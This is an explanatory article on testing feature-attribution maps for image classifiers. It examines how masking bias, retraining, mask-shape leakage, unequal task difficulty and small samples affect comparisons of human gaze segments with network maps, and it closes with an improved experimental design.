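A classification test gives information that a similarity score can't, but a network may fail on a segment for reasons unrelated to the area it shows. Müller and colleagues had a ResNet-152 trained on complete photographs classify pictures that were 95 percent black. People know to ignore a black mask, but a network that wasn't trained on masked pictures may treat the black as part of the scene.

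### What black masks do to a network

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, divided ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of them. A ResNet-50 soon changed its answers, even when the least important patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, most of its new answers had little to do with the original ones. With half of the picture black, it answered "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton" far too often. The network seems to have classified the pattern of black squares, which looks a little like a crossword, instead of the photograph.

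Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias, and it can make a good map indistinguishable from a useless one. They ranked the patches with LIME, an attribution method that hides parts of a picture and records how the answer changes. Then they blacked out the highest-ranked patches. The ResNet's answers changed about equally fast whether the ranking came from its own LIME map, came from another network's map or was random.

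The mask can't fully explain the results of Müller and colleagues. Their network had the right class among its top five for 16 of the 20 drawn segments of lighthouses and windmills, although those were also 95 percent black. The amount of black was the same for all four sources, so it can't explain why their results differed, but the shape of the black area might.

The network's wrong answers would help to settle this. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, use a measure that compares the answers to complete and to masked pictures:

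$$B = \sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of complete pictures that the network assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of masked ones. If masking leaves the shares unchanged, $B$ is 0. If a network labels half of a set of brain scans "healthy" and half "tumour", but labels 90 percent "healthy" once masks cover part of each scan, $B$ is about .37. A value of 0 doesn't prove that the masks did no harm. In a set with equal numbers of lighthouses and windmills, $B$ would also be 0 if the masks made the network label every lighthouse a windmill and every windmill a lighthouse.

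Müller and colleagues published how often the network was right, but not which classes it predicted when it was wrong. If it assigned gaze segments of lighthouses, offices and deserts to the same few unrelated classes, the mask would be the likely cause of the errors.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) suggests reducing the bias by blurring the hidden area or having another program fill it with plausible content, though it adds that there is no agreement on the best way to erase information. Here, either method can leave the network classifying more than the segment, because a blurred sea still looks like a sea, and a program that fills in the surroundings of a white tower on rocks may well paint a sea.

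Vision transformers offer a cleaner solution, because researchers can leave out the hidden patches. Jain and colleagues tested a transformer this way, and it mostly kept its original answer even when large parts of the image were missing. A ResNet can't skip patches because its filters need a complete rectangle, so the researchers trained a new one on photographs with half of the patches blacked out at random. It changed its answers much less than the original ResNet when patches were removed, and its own LIME map now worked better than the other rankings.

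Sridhar and colleagues correct the network's output without changing the network. If $z$ is the list of class scores for a masked picture, they replace it with $Wz + b$, choosing $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected output matches the network's output for the complete picture. This takes little compute, but a network with 365 classes needs 133,590 numbers for the correction, and the researchers warn of overfitting when there are many classes. They tested the method only on medical data, using a vision transformer for the images. Their heaviest masks covered 15 of 16 patches, which is close to the 95 percent in the segment experiment. The method might also work for a ResNet and photographs of scenes, but they didn't test this.

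### Segments made of separate blobs

Masking matters most for the gaze segments. People could easily interpret them, but the network mostly failed to. Müller and colleagues propose two ways to check whether the blobs and their sharp edges caused this failure.

One test is to make the network's own map look like a gaze map. Researchers would take an attribution method that scores single pixels, such as Integrated Gradients, and place a bell-shaped blob around each pixel, using the network's weights in place of fixation durations. If the network then fails on segments from its own map, the blobs are the cause. Müller and colleagues add that this result could overturn their conclusion that people and the network largely agree about attribution methods, since people might do just as well with the blobs as before.

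The other check is to replace the hard mask with gradual darkening, so that areas with more gaze are brighter. If sharp edges caused the failure, the network should now do better. But gradual darkening also reveals parts of the picture that the hard mask hid, and that alone might improve the network's performance. Researchers would need to darken the drawings and the network's maps in the same way and check whether the network improves most on the gaze segments.

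Müller and colleagues conclude that people pay little attention to how a segment looks as long as its content is visible. This may be true of blobs the size of central vision but not of scattered pixels, which gave people trouble in an experiment by Lu and colleagues (2021). However, that experiment compared different attribution methods, which may also have selected different content.

### Frozen and retrained networks

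Because of the masking problem, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, argued for retraining the network instead of testing a frozen one. Their remove-and-retrain test replaces the most heavily weighted pixels of every training and test picture with the average colour, then trains a new network from random starting values on the altered pictures. If the map ranked informative pixels first, accuracy should drop sharply. The keep-and-retrain test that Rong and colleagues used for birds does the opposite and keeps only the most heavily weighted pixels.

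Retraining can greatly change the result of a classification test. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68 percent of complete ImageNet photographs correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels, the same network's accuracy without retraining fell to 0.5 percent, but a new network trained on such pictures reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information about the class was still there, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on pictures like these.

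Without retraining, even the worst possible map can look good. Hooker and colleagues made an artificial data set in which only 4 of 16 inputs were informative, and ranked the 12 useless ones first. A frozen model's accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless inputs, which made the ranking look correct. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone.

In Hooker and colleagues' main experiments, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than a random ranking at finding informative pixels. These methods may still have correctly reported what the original network used, because the test trains a new network on images with the top-ranked pixels removed, and that network may use other pixels. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative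 for the original network too. Steady accuracy is weaker evidence that the removed pixels were uninformative. If the lamp room and the base of a lighthouse are each enough to identify it, a map may correctly mark the lamp room, and a new network will still do well after its removal by relying on the base.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that the test can even reward a map unrelated to the network. For example, pictures might have two pixels, each black or white at random, with the first pixel alone determining the class. One attribution method marks the first pixel for some networks and the second for others, so its map contains information about the network. Another method always marks the first pixel. Removing that pixel destroys all information about the class, so this method gets a perfect score even though its map is the same for every network.

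Something similar happens with real photographs. Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps without using the network or the picture, so the blurring couldn't add information about the network. But the blurred maps scored better in 76 of 81 comparisons. They also scored better in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a later test by Rong and colleagues (2022). *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) reports that ROAD avoids 99 percent of the computation needed for retraining. The survey adds that remove-and-retrain can rank attribution methods differently depending on whether the most or the least relevant pixels are removed first.

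The advantage of blurred maps seems to come from the shape of the area they remove. On photographs of 200 bird species, Song and colleagues removed half of the pixels, either scattered at random or as a single randomly placed rectangle. Retrained networks reached 71 percent accuracy with the scattered gaps and 28 percent with the rectangle. With 90 percent of the pixels removed, the figures were 62 and 5 percent. Position also matters here, because a rectangle that covers 90 percent of a picture leaves only the edges, which show little of the bird.

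Keep-and-retrain should have the opposite bias, because scattered pixels preserve a rough impression of the whole bird. That bias would have helped a pixel-level method such as Integrated Gradients more than gaze, so it can't explain why the network trained on gaze segments did better in Rong's bird test.

### How a mask can give away the class

A retrained network can also learn from the outline of a segment. Suppose people's drawings of lighthouses are always tall and narrow and their drawings of deserts always wide and flat. A new network could then tell the two apart perfectly even if every visible pixel were grey. Information theory separates the two sources of information:

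$$I(X';Y) = I(M;Y) + I(X';Y \mid M)$$

Here $Y$ is the class, $X'$ is the masked picture, $M$ is the mask, and $I$ measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term on the right is what the mask alone reveals about the class, and the second is what the visible pixels add. The equation holds if the mask can be determined from the masked picture. In the example, the first term is 1 bit, the maximum for two equally common classes. A retrained network's accuracy reflects the sum of the two terms, although only the second concerns the content of the image areas.

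Researchers can check for such a leak by training another network on the masks alone. If this network does better than chance, part of the accuracy in the main test may come from the outlines. Researchers could also use identical discs to cut out all the segments, which removes differences in shape but not in position.

A frozen network can't learn new associations between masks and classes during the test, but a mask's outline may still resemble a shape the network learned in training. This could have affected the results for object photographs. Drawings of lighthouses roughly follow the tower, so the mask itself would be tower-shaped. XRAI's regions also follow visible edges, whereas gaze and Grad-CAM segments are blobs. The network did best with drawings, second best with XRAI and worst with gaze and Grad-CAM, as one would expect if outlines helped.

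If the network was responding to the outline of the drawn segments, the success of the drawings is weaker evidence that Grad-CAM marked the wrong areas. Filling the segments with plain grey would test this, because a network that still classified the image as "lighthouse" would be responding to the outline.

### Two answers against 365

The human and network tasks also differed greatly in difficulty. People could be right half the time by guessing, but five random guesses among the network's 365 classes would include the right one only 1.4 percent of the time.

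Correcting for guessing doubles people's error rates but hardly changes the network's results. For Grad-CAM segments of objects, the network's top-5 accuracy falls only from 30 to 29 percent. Even after the correction, the tasks aren't equally hard, because a person in the second experiment only had to tell a lighthouse from a windmill, while the network also had to rule out 363 other scenes.

The network could easily do the human task if only its probabilities for the two relevant classes were compared. Suppose it is shown part of an office and gives "office" a probability of .001 and "dining room" .0002. Neither class is likely to be in its top five, so this would be a failure under the published measure. But "office" is five times as probable as "dining room", so the network would be right if the choice were only between those two. It could therefore have some ability to tell the rooms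 apart despite its top-5 accuracy of zero on indoor scenes. The images and code are public, so other researchers could check this without testing more people.

Researchers could also make the human task more like the network's. Müller and colleagues suggest showing the possible answers only after the segment, because people who have just read "desert" may look for signs of a desert instead of working out what they see. Asking people to name the scene freely would make the tasks even more alike, but researchers would have to decide whether an answer such as "workplace" counts as "office".

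### Twenty-five people, one network and 20 photographs

Each human segment came from the combined maps of 25 people, and each network segment came from a single network. Combining maps removes many individual errors. Suppose each person independently has a 60 percent chance of marking the more informative of two areas. The majority of 25 people will then mark it about 85 percent of the time. A single network with the same 60 percent chance would stay at 60 percent, so its segments would be worse even though it was as accurate as any one person. A fairer comparison would use maps from single people or combine the maps of many separately trained networks.

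The same network both produced and judged segments, while the people who judged segments had not produced any. This should have favoured the network's segments, so the success of the drawings is more surprising. Müller and colleagues needed to use the same network to test whether its maps were accurate, but they point out that their results can't show whether people and networks in general benefit from the same areas. Carter and colleagues' results are a reason to take this limitation seriously, because pixels that one ResNet18 classified almost perfectly were of little use to another.

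The test also used only 20 photographs per type, so a single photograph changes the network's accuracy by .05. The network recognised 16 photographs from drawings (.80) and 10 from XRAI (.50). The 95 percent confidence intervals overlap, running from about .58 to .92 for drawings and from .30 to .70 for XRAI. A paired test is more sensitive, but its result depends on which photographs the network recognised. If it recognised from drawings every photograph that it recognised from XRAI, chance would produce a gap this large about 3 percent of the time. If the two sets of recognised photographs overlapped as little as possible, chance would produce such a gap 18 percent of the time.

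A network that scores zero may still be able to recognise some offices and dining rooms from a certain kind of segment. If it could recognise 14 percent of all such rooms this way, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of missing all 20 in the test.

Twenty-four people judged every segment, and the significance tests compared averages for each person. Other people would therefore probably respond to these 60 photographs in the same way, but the tests don't establish that the results would be the same with other lighthouses, let alone with bridges or churches.

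### When the selection decides the result

The recognition gap illustrates how a difference between people and machines can depend on who selected the pictures. Ullman and colleagues (2016) searched for the smallest parts of photographs that people could still recognise. *Structured learning and detailed interpretation of minimal object images* (2017) explains that the search covered all positions and sizes, and that a surprisingly small further reduction made almost all of these minimal images unrecognisable. The recognition gap is the resulting drop in the proportion of people who recognise the image. If 90 percent of people recognise the minimal image and 20 percent recognise the slightly smaller version, the gap is 0.7.

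*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) gives the recognition gap as .71 for people and .14 for computer vision algorithms. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the models of the time lacked. However, a minimal image is defined as one that people can recognise but no longer recognise when it is made smaller. The search for such images therefore guarantees a large gap for people, but not for algorithms, because the images aren't selected to be at the limit of what an algorithm can recognise.

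Srivastava and colleagues (2019) later had a machine select the pictures. With these pictures, a deep network had a moderately high recognition gap and people had a low one. The selection procedure differed from Ullman's, so the two studies aren't exact opposites. Even so, the original difference can't be taken as a fixed property of people and machines.

The same caution applies to the 5 percent segments, on which people did much better than the network. Testing people and the network with segments of several sizes would show the size at which each begins to fail.

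### Why not show the whole picture?

Many of these problems would disappear if people simply saw the complete photograph with the map on top. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, did this with 320 people, who had to decide whether a network's answer to a picture was correct. Everyone saw the network's confidence, and some groups also saw a map. The pictures included ordinary photographs and ones that the researchers had subtly altered to mislead the network. These are the percentages of correct decisions:

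| What people saw besides the confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map of conspicuous objects | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the areas that make the network most confident when shown alone. A separate program with no access to the network's decision produced the map of conspicuous objects, yet people did about as well with that map as with Grad-CAM.

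Such maps sometimes help, although the usual summary is that they don't. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, accuracy was 84.8 percent with the network's confidence alone and as high as 88.8 percent with a map, when results were weighted by how often easy and hard cases occur. But the map of conspicuous objects also produced a gain, so people can benefit from a map that contains no information about what the network used.

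### A design that would separate the readings

Segments are still the better test, but the experiment needs more controls. A design that addressed the problems above could look like this:

1. Train several networks of the same design from different starting values, on complete photographs and on photographs with random patches missing. The networks then know masks, and random masks reveal nothing about the class.
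2. Make maps from single people and single networks as well as combined maps from equal numbers of each.
3. Cut segments of several sizes from every map in the same way, and add randomly placed segments as a baseline.
4. Give the segments to new viewers, to the network that produced the map, to another network of the same design, and to a network retrained on segments. Everyone chooses among the same answers, and no viewer sees the same photograph twice.
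5. Train one more network on the masks alone, to measure what their shape and position give away.
6. Repeat the test with the mapped area hidden and the rest of the photograph visible.

The random segments would be especially useful for landscapes. If any patch of sand is enough to recognise a desert, random patches should work nearly as well as mapped ones, and low overlap between maps would mean little. Testing areas on the other network of the same design would show whether an area is useful in general or only to the network whose map highlighted it.

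Hiding the mapped area is a useful test when a network needs a combination of areas, such as the middle and the base of a tower. Covering the base in the complete photograph should lower the network's confidence even if the base alone isn't enough to identify the tower, unless another area can take its place.

The experiment needs many more photographs, about 170 of each type, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 65 percent accuracy. Somewhat fewer would be enough if the sources tend to succeed on the same photographs. Each participant would need several sessions or would see only part of the set.

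Parts of this design already exist. The experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* used different segment sizes and showed nobody the same picture twice, and the 2026 study of vision-language models hid parts of otherwise complete pictures.

The test remains less informative about people than about networks. Researchers can give a network's segments back to the same network, which has no memory of the original photograph. A person who marked the lamp room may remember the lighthouse, so other people have to classify the segment. Their answers can only show whether the lamp room is useful. To find out whether people rely on it, researchers could cover it in complete photographs and measure how quickly new viewers name the scene. If viewers are slower than when an equally large part of the tower is covered, they were probably using the lamp room.
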